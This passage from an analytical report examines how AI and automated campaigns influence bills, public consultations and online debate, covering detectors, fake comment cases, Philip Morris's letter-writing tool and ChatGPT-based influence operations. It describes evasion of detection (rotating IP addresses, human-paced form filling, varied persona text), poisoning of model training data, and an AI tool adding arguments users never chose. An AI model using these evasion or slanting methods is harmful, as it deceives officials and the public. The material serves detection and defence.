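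A stricter cut-off makes individual flags more reliable. When Suvanto and colleagues raised it to about 8, false positives among the British statements from 2021 fell almost to zero, and the detector could still classify about 90% of the statements. The Swedish whole-text flags are even more reliable. Only one motion in roughly 3,000 triggered a false flag in 2021–22, so if that rate has held, nearly all of the recent flags are correct.

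The false positive rate may have risen, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it. This is hard to check, since no text published since 2022 is certain to be free of AI. A parliament could test for it by having a few volunteers write without AI each year and running the detector on their texts. The detector was also trained on text from models released long after 2023, so it may miss text from older chatbots. If so, AI use began earlier and has risen less steeply than the figures suggest.

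The study appeared in June 2026, but the whole-text rate in Sweden had already reached 1.85% in the 2023–24 session. If the Swedish parliament had trained a similar detector on the chatbots of the time and run it every session, it could have had the warning roughly two years sooner.

### What style cannot show

Suvanto and colleagues' detector cannot detect whether AI changed a policy because of how they trained it. Each machine-written example was generated from a summary of a human-written one, so each pair expressed the same position, and the detector learned to distinguish only the wording. If a lawyer wrote every word of Priestley's Vermont bill, the detector would probably not flag it, even though the idea came through a chatbot.

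Drafting errors come closer to showing that AI has changed a bill's substance. Wade Ballou, who ran the House drafting office until 2024, says that AI cannot determine whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* also reports that AI drafts sometimes define "state" as the 50 states alone, which would exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. That definition is a policy choice the sponsor may never have considered. Congressional staff who draft with AI also reportedly know their own bills less well, so fewer people can tell whether a clause is deliberate.

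### Tracing copied passages

Researchers can trace some of a bill's substance to its source by comparing its text with other documents. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, did this with 1,804 state and federal bills about AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. The study included bills that would regulate or study AI, regardless of whether AI had helped write them.

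The team compared the bills with three model bills, templates that outside groups offer to legislators. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). A program split each document into sentences and measured how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into another. The team called a bill highly similar if it matched at least ten of the model's sentences by 80% or more, counting only sentences of ten words or longer.

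Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model bill, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but left out the part on data security. The ACLU had an interest in the subject because it had endorsed that act, but anyone can repeat its comparison.

This method can give early warning because it works on the day a bill is published, often months before a vote. Journalists at The Record had already found Workday's language in six state bills in 2024. The number of bills resembling Workday's model fell from five that year to one in early 2025, but the 2025 count covers less than four months, which may explain part of the fall. Pham and colleagues think that the press coverage and opposition may also have contributed.

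The comparison is much weaker against AI rewording. One of the six bills in The Record's investigation, from Connecticut, fell below the similarity threshold even though journalists had linked it to a model bill. The method would be even more likely to miss a bill that an LLM had reworded. The team also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related terms, keeping 23% of the text on average. That was sensible for a study of AI policy, but the text they cut could contain a lobbyist's clause.

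A researcher could adapt the method by asking the main chatbots to draft a bill from its stated purpose, perhaps fifty times each. If a provision appeared in most of those drafts and in the real bill, but in no earlier law or model bill, the researcher would have a reason to ask the sponsor where it came from. The match would not prove that AI drafted the provision, since a competent lawyer might choose the same one.

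### Comparing drafts and keeping logs

The sponsor's instructions, the AI's draft and the final bill together reveal more than the final bill alone. Suppose a member asks for grants to every state, the AI's draft defines "state" as the 50 states, and the final bill keeps that definition. Anyone with all three documents can see that the exclusion of Washington, D.C., first appeared in the AI's draft. A lawyer can then ask the member before the vote whether she wanted that exclusion.

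The House drafting office's Comparative Print Suite shows staff how a proposal would alter existing law, and returns an error when it cannot locate where a change belongs. It can reveal the effect of a narrow definition, but not who or what suggested it. To trace the source, an office needs a version log recording the instruction, the model and its version, the output, and each later edit with the name of the person who made it. Published records rarely contain this much detail. For example, DSIT's *Consult*, an entry in the British government's register of algorithmic tools, gives the tool's purpose and the team responsible for it, but does not document what happened in any one consultation.

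Even a complete log cannot show what the member would have proposed without AI. To estimate that, a drafting office could give several lawyers the same instructions, let half of them use AI, and compare the resulting provisions. Cary Coglianese, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, suggests a similar test in which people and LLMs look for errors in the same draft. Trials like these take expensive staff time, so an office could run them on only a few bills a year.

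Logs also depend on honest users. If a staffer drafts on a private account and pastes in the result, the official system records only a block of finished text added all at once. The drafting office could ask how the staffer wrote it, but text from a lobbyist, or from a colleague who works in another program, would look the same in the log.

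## Documented campaigns aimed at public consultations

An agency can't require people who answer a public consultation to keep logs, as a drafting office can with its own staff. It sees only the finished comment, the name the sender typed and some technical data about the connection. Investigators, journalists and officials have documented four campaigns, in the United States, Britain and the European Union, well enough to establish what was submitted, what revealed the campaign and how close the decision was by then. Only the two most recent are known to have involved AI tools. The older two show how much campaigners could already do without them.

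### Fake comments before LLMs

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, planned to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the report's opening example, a comment supporting repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

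Two operations on opposite sides of the dispute produced about 16 million of the fake comments. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of them, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). It hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers, to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The campaign aimed to give the FCC "cover" for the repeal, according to an internal planning document quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021) reports that investigators found no proof that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments opposing repeal,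 according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The coalition paid about 50 cents per fake comment. Weiss's estimate for the Idaho test works out to less than ten cents per comment, and each comment was different. This kind of campaign was possible before LLMs, but they made it cheaper and harder to spot.

The fake comments came to light because they carried the names of real people. In late November 2017 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, set up a web page where New Yorkers could search the FCC's database for their own names and report comments they had not sent (Robertson, 2017, *New York attorney general asks people to report fake net neutrality comments*). Schneiderman also asked the FCC to postpone its vote. The FCC refused, saying that its chairman, Ajit Pai, had not relied on any of the fake comments in drafting the proposal,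 according to the Hot Air blog post *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality* (2021). The FCC voted to repeal the net neutrality rules on 14 December.

Pai's explanation is plausible, since the FCC had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived, but an agency accused of relying on fraud would be expected to give that explanation whether or not it was true. The full account came almost three and a half years after the vote. The main consequence by then was that three of the lead generators paid $4.4 million, slightly more than the coalition had spent on the comments. The broadband companies had broken no law.

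### Ninety thousand ticked boxes

The British government's consultation on smoking and youth vaping ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023. Officials excluded 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots, nearly all of which opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. In October 2026 Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a short paper on the case in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports their calculation that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the bots had been included. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6% were in favour. At most about 5,700 genuine respondents were therefore opposed or unsure, and the bots outnumbered them by roughly 16 to 1.

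This case is good evidence of an attempt to distort a consultation, but it is no evidence of AI influence. Many headlines, including the one in IBTimes UK, blamed AI, but the paper describes automated responses without identifying the technology. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also refers only to bots and automation. The bots ticked multiple-choice answers and left all 27 comment boxes empty, and all but two of them answered just three questions. A short script that submits the same answers repeatedly can do this, and programmers could write such scripts long before LLMs existed. IBTimes UK also mentions "heavily duplicated wording", but the bots repeated a pattern of ticks and did not write any words.

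Officials detected the bots from how the responses were submitted. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that the data did not match the route a person would take through the questionnaire. Many responses were also duplicates sent in quick succession from a few IP addresses. These signs would work just as well for detecting fluent LLM prose, because they do not depend on the text. But an operator can avoid them by using many addresses and having software complete the form page by page at human speed. Weiss's program had already switched to new addresses when the Idaho site blocked the first one.

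Nobody outside the government can say how accurate the screening was. The health department refused Maani and Gilmore's request for all the responses because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for national security and law enforcement, but later released a summary and the content of the responses without the technical data. The department has a reason for secrecy, because publishing its exact rules would help the next operator. But the secrecy leaves the false positive rate unknown, and a genuine respondent excluded by mistake would never find out.

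On the day the consultation closed, the UK government's *Plans progressed to create a smokefree generation* reported roughly 25,000 responses, close to the final count of 27,921 valid ones. Officials had therefore probably already set the bot responses aside, unless most of them arrived in the last few hours. According to Parallel Parliament, the government published its decision on 29 January 2024, nearly eight weeks after the consultation closed.

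Even an undetected flood of responses might not have changed the policy, because the King's Speech on 7 November, halfway through the consultation, announced legislation covering most of the proposals. The ban on disposable vapes went ahead separately and took effect in June 2025.

It is not known who sent the bots. Maani and Gilmore consider the pattern consistent with the tobacco industry's past conduct and point to an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026). But the industry's earlier campaigns used mass recruitment and postcards, not bots. Vape makers and shops were also among the businesses with most to lose from the ban, and the consultation asked respondents about links to the tobacco industry but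 not the vaping industry.

The paper describes this as apparently the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. That may be too strong, because the Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* describes an earlier surge in a US consultation on vaping flavours, which drew more than 525,000 comments. People noticed that the mostly anonymous comments repeated phrases about teenage vaping. However, one of those who raised the alarm was the head of a vaping trade association, and real people could have copied the phrases from a template.

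### Five replies in Los Angeles

The clean-air rules in the Los Angeles case would have pushed manufacturers to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps, with a target of 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Canary Media's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* reports that manufacturers would also have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The regulator's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, so two changed votes would have reversed the result.

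Staff became suspicious of the more than 20,000 opposing comments after examining their language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to an email. They then contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, Planning Magazine reports. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment.

Three out of five replies provide almost no information about the other 20,000 comments. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of disowned comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (the 95% confidence interval). They were almost certainly not a random sample, because someone whose name has been misused has more reason to reply than someone who sent a comment and forgot about it. An invented person, however, cannot reply at all. Among the 175 or so people contacted, the number of false comments could be anywhere from 3 to 173. The replies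 are evidence that someone used at least a few names without permission, although a person can also forget having clicked on a petition.

A spokeswoman for the regulator told Government Technology that it was concerned about the comments' authenticity but had received too few replies to be sure. The regulator also did not conclude that AI had written them. The evidence for AI is that the campaign used CiviClick, which has AI tools, but this does not show how much of the text those tools wrote.

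In February 2026, after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to look into possible fraud (CleanTechnica, 2026). No formal investigation had begun when Canary Media covered the request. In a statement published by EcoVote, the groups conceded that nobody knew who had funded the campaign, whose identities it had used or whether anyone had broken the law. They also mentioned similar complaints about CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina, where residents denied sending messages officials had received in their names. Complaints from two states make an innocent mix-up less likely, but they are still allegations.

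### A cigarette company's writing tool

The best evidence of AI text in a consultation comes from the European Union, where most senders seem to have been real people. The European Commission is preparing the biggest tightening of EU tobacco rules in 15 years. Much of it concerns vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches, which earn Philip Morris 40% of its revenue, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. According to Eunews, the consultation drew more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations draw fewer than 1,000.

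Philip Morris put up yellow posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code. The code opened a tool that presented multiple-choice questions and could then generate a first-person text, which the user could send to the Commission. People in the Netherlands did so more than 700 times.

Two Dutch newsrooms, NOS and Pointer, ran about 65,000 responses to the European tobacco consultation from 15 countries through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. DutchNews.nl reports that about 30% appeared to be AI-written, while Eunews, quoting Pointer, gives 35%. Pangram flagged 71% of the 786 Dutch responses, and Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) gives 68% for France. Because these rates are so high, detector errors matter much less here than in the British parliamentary statements. If Pangram wrongly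 flagged 5% of human texts, the corrected Dutch figure would still be about 69%.

A detector can't tell which chatbot user produced a text, so linking the responses to the company took more work. The journalists attributed 370 contributions to Philip Morris's tool with a high degree of certainty, according to *Netherlands*, an article by the anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac. The article also attributes nine in ten Dutch-language responses to the tool. That fits the 700 uses but is nearly twice the number the journalists could confirm, so 370 is the safer figure. Pangram flagged about 560 Dutch responses, and the remaining 190 or so could have come from the same tool or from people who used a chatbot on their own.

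Only 6 of the 370 supported stricter rules. This alone does not prove that the tool was slanted, because people who scan a poster in a tobacco shop are mostly smokers, and most of them probably opposed the rules already. The texts it produced are stronger evidence. The AI Incident Database notes reports that the tool sometimes added points that users had not selected. Its texts also portrayed alternatives to cigarettes favourably, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*, which covers a ruling against the campaign by the Dutch advertising watchdog. Someone worried only about the price of nicotine pouches could therefore have sent the Commission an argument about the pouches' health benefits that they had never considered. Researchers could measure the slant directly by giving the tool every combination of answers, including those in favour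 of strict rules, and counting the arguments it added on each side.

Eunews reports that Philip Morris defended the campaign as a contribution to public debate and denies that it "rigged" the consultation. Part of this defence is reasonable, because smokers have a real stake in tobacco law and many would not have written to the Commission without help. The Critic made a similar case about an earlier EU consultation on tobacco taxes, arguing that its 18,480 responses were few compared with the 4.6 million that Europeans sent about daylight saving time, and that campaigning charities also hand out ready-made text. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that the Commission suspected coordination there because thousands of mostly anonymous responses arrived in the final hours, along with some apparently faked in the names of public health experts.

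Officials can recognise a charity's template letter because the same sentences turn up hundreds of times. Philip Morris's tool instead turned one company's arguments into hundreds of personal letters, and Génération Sans Tabac writes that the company concealed its identity while doing so. An official who read one of the letters would have taken it for a citizen's own reasoning. If influence is illegitimate when someone hides who is speaking, the concealment is the problem, and using the same tool with the company's name on every letter would have been ordinary lobbying.

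### How much warning each sign gave

| Campaign | What gave it away | When the sign appeared | Decision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality | Comments in the names of people who had not sent them | Late November 2017 | 14 December 2017 | About three weeks |
| British vaping consultation | Answers that did not fit the form's route, duplicates, few IP addresses | Probably by 6 December 2023 | 29 January 2024 | Nearly eight weeks |
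| Los Angeles clean-air rules | Three of five senders disowned their comments | Public in February 2026 | June 2025 | About minus eight months |
| EU tobacco rules | Posters in shops, then a detector and tracing to the tool | June 2026 | Law still in preparation | Positive, length unknown |

*Philip Morris Accused of Using AI to Manipulate EU Tobacco Policy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor dated 5 June 2026, reports that health organisations and doctors had made formal complaints about Philip Morris's tool. The Commission was still working on the rules a month later, so it can discount the letters before it proposes anything. It has this chance largely because EU laws take so long to make. The same investigation would have come too late for a local board voting the following week.

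In the net neutrality case, three weeks would have been enough if Schneiderman, who spotted the problem, had been able to delay the vote, but he could only ask for a delay. The British officials could act without permission because they ran the consultation and already had the technical data. The usefulness of a warning therefore depends on who receives it as well as when. A legislature could, for example, require agencies to publish any evidence of false comments before voting, and to extend the deadline if the evidence is serious.

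The table includes only campaigns that were detected, four in all. An operator who used many addresses, varied the text and invented plausible residents would not appear in it, so the table probably makes detection look easier than it is.

### Stopping machines and impostors

The cheapest safeguard is a rate limit, which caps how many responses an agency accepts from one IP address in a given time. It would have slowed the British bots only slightly. Over the 56-day consultation, a limit of one response per hour would have let each address send 1,344 responses, so an operator with 68 addresses could have sent all 90,835. The same limit would have blocked genuine respondents in a university or hospital where hundreds of people share an address.

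CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, have a similar weakness. AI systems can now solve many of these puzzles, which also block some people with disabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* lists CAPTCHAs among the remedies proposed in James's report. Maani and Gilmore accept that both tools make automated campaigns harder but say they don't remove the incentive to run them. Neither tool would have stopped Philip Morris's letters, because real people sent them.

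Contacting a random sample of senders would detect stolen names, which were the main problem in the American cases. The contact has to start while the consultation is open. If 10% of the comments are false and the people named in them are as likely to reply as anyone else, only 29 replies are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false comment (1 − 0.9²⁹). Estimating the share of false comments to within ten percentage points takes about 100 replies. At the response rate in Los Angeles, that would mean contacting some 3,500 people, and the 3% who answered might still differ from those who didn't. Phone calls or letters to home addresses should produce more replies than email.

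An agency can get some of the same protection automatically by emailing every sender a copy of the comment and a link to disown it. That works only if the operator used the victim's real email address. If the address is also false, a searchable database like New York's helps, because victims can search for their own names without waiting for the agency to find them.

Identity checks are harder to get past, because a campaigner would need someone's documents or login as well as their name, but they also exclude more genuine people. The British consultation was partly about children who vape, and 248 of its respondents were under 18, an age at which many people have no official identification. Others may have documents but fear that an employer will see what they wrote. If a check had put off one genuine respondent in five, the consultation would have lost about 5,600 people to keep out bots,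 which officials removed without one. Most consultations would do better to make the check optional and report verified and unverified responses separately. A disagreement between the two groups would be a warning sign but not proof of fraud, because people willing to verify their identity may hold different views.

James's report also proposed that legislators ban comments sent in someone's name without express permission, with heavy penalties for impersonating many people at once. The broadband companies escaped punishment, and the ban would close that gap only if prosecutors could prove that a client knew what its contractors were doing. It would not have stopped the British bots, because nobody has found their operator.

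In June 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It advised agencies to consider tests that distinguish people from machines, and to flag or separately store comments they have identified as computer-generated. It said that people whose names were misused should be able to have the comment anonymised or removed, even after the deadline. It also suggested that agencies let campaign organisers submit one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of near-identical ones.

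The advice on misused names and joint signatures still holds, since it doesn't depend on how the text was written. The advice on flagging is harder to follow now because it dates from more than a year before ChatGPT, when a computer-generated comment usually meant one that no citizen had asked for. An agency that flagged every AI-written text today would group a bot's output with a letter from a pensioner who asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint. In the Dutch case, it would have flagged the roughly 190 responses that nobody has firmly linked to Philip Morris along with the 370 that have been.

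### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

Flooding a consultation makes sense only if officials count responses. An agency that judged comments by what they add would have learned nothing from 90,835 identical sets of ticks, and would have treated the letters from Philip Morris's tool as the handful of arguments the company supplied. This safeguard needs no detector and doesn't make it harder for anyone to comment.

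Counting consultation responses is a bad way to measure public opinion, even when every response is genuine. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents to the British consultation but 8.7% of the population, and Scots were overrepresented. The 79.6% support for restricting disposable vapes therefore applies only to the people who chose to reply, and a representative poll would be a much better guide to what the public thinks. The government still reported a percentage for each question and described respondents as "strongly in favour" of the ban. Campaigners have a reason to inflate such figures as long as agencies publish them.

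Politicians may consider the number of objections regardless of the rules. The Los Angeles board includes elected officials, who can see 20,000 objections as 20,000 potential votes. They have reason to care, since a large genuine response shows that people feel strongly. Weighing arguments also favours organisations that can pay a lawyer to write a good one, an imbalance that AI could reduce.

It is also vulnerable to invented experience. A claim that a vape helped someone stop smoking matters only if that person exists and it happened. Officials can ask for details or check a few such accounts before relying on them, but they cannot do this for thousands. They can also consider who is responding. The British government asked every respondent about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed one. It summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding policy, because an international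 treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend more questions of this kind. The question relies on honest answers, and it would have been little help with smokers who sent letters from a tool whose owner they may not have known.

### When the letters are genuine

Even an agency that excluded every bot and every stolen name could receive more text than its staff can read, because AI makes it almost effortless to write a long, competent letter. The lawyers in the US House drafting office already face this problem with AI-written bills that real offices have sent them. Consultations are more exposed to it because anyone can respond.

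The British form had 27 comment boxes of up to 300 words each, so one person could submit 8,100 words. Few people would write that much by hand, but a chatbot can fill all 27 boxes in a minute or two. If all 27,921 valid respondents had used the full allowance, officials would have received about 226 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 15,000 hours to read them, or about nine years of full-time work.

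Small bodies would reach their limit much sooner. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes Maani and Gilmore's warning that consultations with fewer resources may be at greater risk because nobody can screen the responses. If a council receives twice as many letters and hires nobody, each letter gets half the attention, including those from people who wrote their own.

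Stricter limits on length would help, and they would burden participants less than an identity check. A consultation could ask three open questions instead of 27, and ask for facts that only the respondent can supply, such as what a rule would cost their shop. A chatbot can improve the wording of that answer but does not have the figure. However, people could no longer comment in detail on parts of a proposal the agency had not asked about, and agencies consult partly to hear objections they did not expect.

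Most agencies will probably turn to software instead. The British officials already used it in 2023 to group individuals' comments by theme, but read organisations' comments by hand. As in the water review, reading by hand mainly protected organisations. If LLMs do the grouping, AI output can affect the decision through both the letters and the summary. Staff can check the summary by reading a random sample of the original letters in full and noting which arguments were left out.

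## Traces in public debate: social media accounts, chatbot conversations and opinion polls

Officials can count consultation responses and check their origin because they arrive in one place, but the rest of public debate is scattered across social media, private chats and conversations that nobody records. Researchers can look for social media accounts that act together, study chatbot conversations that users have shared, and poll the public. However, they usually observe different people with each method, so it is hard to connect an attempt at influence with a change of opinion.

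### Accounts that behave too much alike

A well-made fake account looks ordinary by itself, but a group of them may behave too similarly to be independent. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that genuine users act fairly independently, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. The method has four steps:

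1. The researcher picks a trace that unconnected people would rarely share, such as the same images, links or posting times.
2. A program records which accounts left which traces. It can give popular ones less weight, because many unconnected accounts will mention the same celebrity.
3. The program links accounts whose traces overlap. One measure divides the number of traces two accounts share by the number that either has left. If one account posted 20 images, another posted 25, and 15 were the same, the overlap is 15/30, or 0.5.
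4. The program drops weak links and groups the accounts that are still connected. A person then inspects each group.

Pacheco and colleagues applied this to 31,772 tweets with images about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. They left out accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images, and matched pictures by colour so that slightly altered copies still counted as matches. In another test, they found six accounts that took turns using seven usernames, some of them pro-Trump and some anti-Trump, apparently to raise money from both sides.

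Timing can also reveal a coordinated group. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for propaganda about Syria that linked accounts if they retweeted the same post within 10 seconds of its appearance. When there are many accounts, some will match by chance. Suppose two unconnected accounts have a 1% chance of both retweeting a given post that quickly. The chance that they do so for three posts is one in a million, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so around 50 unconnected pairs would still match. Researchers therefore keep only the strongest links, which reduces false positives but misses more of the coordinated accounts.

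The accounts in a suspicious group may be run by people, bots or both. Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and human-run accounts working together. The group may also be acting honestly, as when members of a trade union all share a link within minutes of getting the same email. The method does not show whether anyone believed the posts. Its advantage is speed, because it needs no labelled examples from earlier campaigns and can flag accounts once they have repeated themselves a few times, possibly weeks before a vote.

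The method works less well on AI personas because they repeat themselves less. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their slang, profile pictures and posting rhythms, which would remove much of the similarity that detectors rely on. The same argument in a thousand different wordings is much weaker evidence of coordination than a thousand copies of one sentence, because genuine supporters of a cause also share its arguments. A looser threshold would catch more of the swarm but also flag more real movements. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can be used to attack real people.

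### What an AI company can see

When operators use a company's model to run an influence campaign, the company can see their instructions as well as their posts. OpenAI has published reports on such campaigns since 2024. The campaigns it found that year did not reach large audiences, and some of the few real people who responded called the posts fake, according to Michigan Public (2024).

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. The posts alone could not have shown that the operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, or that one group also had ChatGPT edit reports on how to avoid detection by Facebook.

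The accounts also left public traces. OpenAI linked the tariff campaign to accounts spreading a false story about a ChatGPT data leak, partly because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. So at least some campaigns that use AI still make the mistakes that Pacheco's method looks for.

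OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in portraying opposition to them as foreign. However, it also reported that the campaign had exploited existing public concerns, and that it had found no evidence of the campaign spreading beyond its own accounts. These two findings are more credible because they run against OpenAI's interest.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a deception in which AI-written posts played a small part. The posts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed group of experts whose index of national sovereignty favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere.

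OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers the two campaigns that spread furthest. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports how OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which grades campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread.

| Campaign | Disclosed | Measured reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
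| Chinese accounts on US data centres and tariffs | June 2026 | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Russian accounts promoting the Burke Institute | August 2026 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Iranian accounts posing as journalists | October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organisations in Latin America | October 2026 | Public comments by politicians | 5 |

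KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the Russian campaign reached a politician. Its operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event had taken place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who had professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

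Although this is a striking case of foreign influence, it is weak evidence of AI influence, because the trick on the schools might have succeeded without AI. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The Iranian campaign got a lower rating but is better evidence that AI made a difference. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and to write the emails offering those articles to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write anything that legitimate outlets would publish. Getting published was not always difficult, though, since Daily Kos, one of the sites involved, lets anyone post in its community section without staff review.

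The same Iranian operators also wrote social media comments, which typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies. An earlier Russian case shows a similar contrast in reach. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes seven tweets that came from a single prompt and appeared on six accounts, which had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers. One tweet got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media.

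In these cases, reach seems to depend more on access to an existing audience than on the quality or quantity of AI text. An editor who checks that an unknown contributor exists could therefore prevent more harm than a platform that deletes a thousand accounts with no followers. The Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 of the Iranian campaign's articles, says it is reviewing how it handles submissions.

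These reports come late. The first of the Iranian articles appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's disclosure, and the Burke Institute's website was 18 months old when OpenAI described it. The reports also cover only OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI notes that Chinese covert operations favour locally run Chinese open-weight models, whose prompts no AI company sees. Disclosures are therefore good evidence about the campaigns they describe, but a lack of disclosures in a given year would not show that there were few campaigns.

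The operators' accounts of their success are even less reliable. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for but had played no part in, and the Iranian ones used a misleading formula to measure their impact on social media. A campaign that has to impress its funders will exaggerate, and a journalist who obtains its files may repeat the exaggeration.

### From views to opinions

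A post can reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind. To measure its effect, researchers need to know who saw it and what those people believed before and after. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses such data from the 2016 US election. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds.

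Russian posts could have reached an estimated 32 million Americans on Twitter, but 1% of the people surveyed accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

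Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in political views, polarisation or votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale.

The result on votes is less certain than "no detectable effect" suggests. The estimated change in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from −1.15 to +0.78. Eady and colleagues describe Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, as his narrowest victory, but he won Michigan and Pennsylvania by less, and those three states decided the election. The data don't suggest that the posts changed the outcome, but they can't quite rule out an effect large enough to do so.

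The findings also concern one platform and one campaign run by people. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to see the posts, did not examine images, and could not measure how the public argument about Russian interference affected trust in the election. By election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people followed. If an AI swarm's messages spread the same way, deleting its accounts after the messages had caught on would not remove most of the accounts sharing them.

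### Propaganda written for machines

Some websites seem to be written for AI models instead of people. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to run such sites, but the evidence is circumstantial. Schroeder and colleagues point to the network's copied articles, lack of human visitors and awkward page design. They conclude that its main audience is web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training AI, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

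That is reasonable evidence of intent, though a contractor who wanted to impress a sponsor cheaply might build similar sites. It is not evidence that the tactic works. Waight and colleagues' research on state media makes that plausible, but a government that controls much of the text in a language has a far greater advantage than a network of obscure websites. A stronger test would be to check whether retrained models start repeating false claims found only on those websites.

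This sign could have a long lead time. The websites are public before a developer trains its next model on them, so the developer can leave them out of the training data. The operator can then register new domains, but each one has to go undetected until the next round of training.

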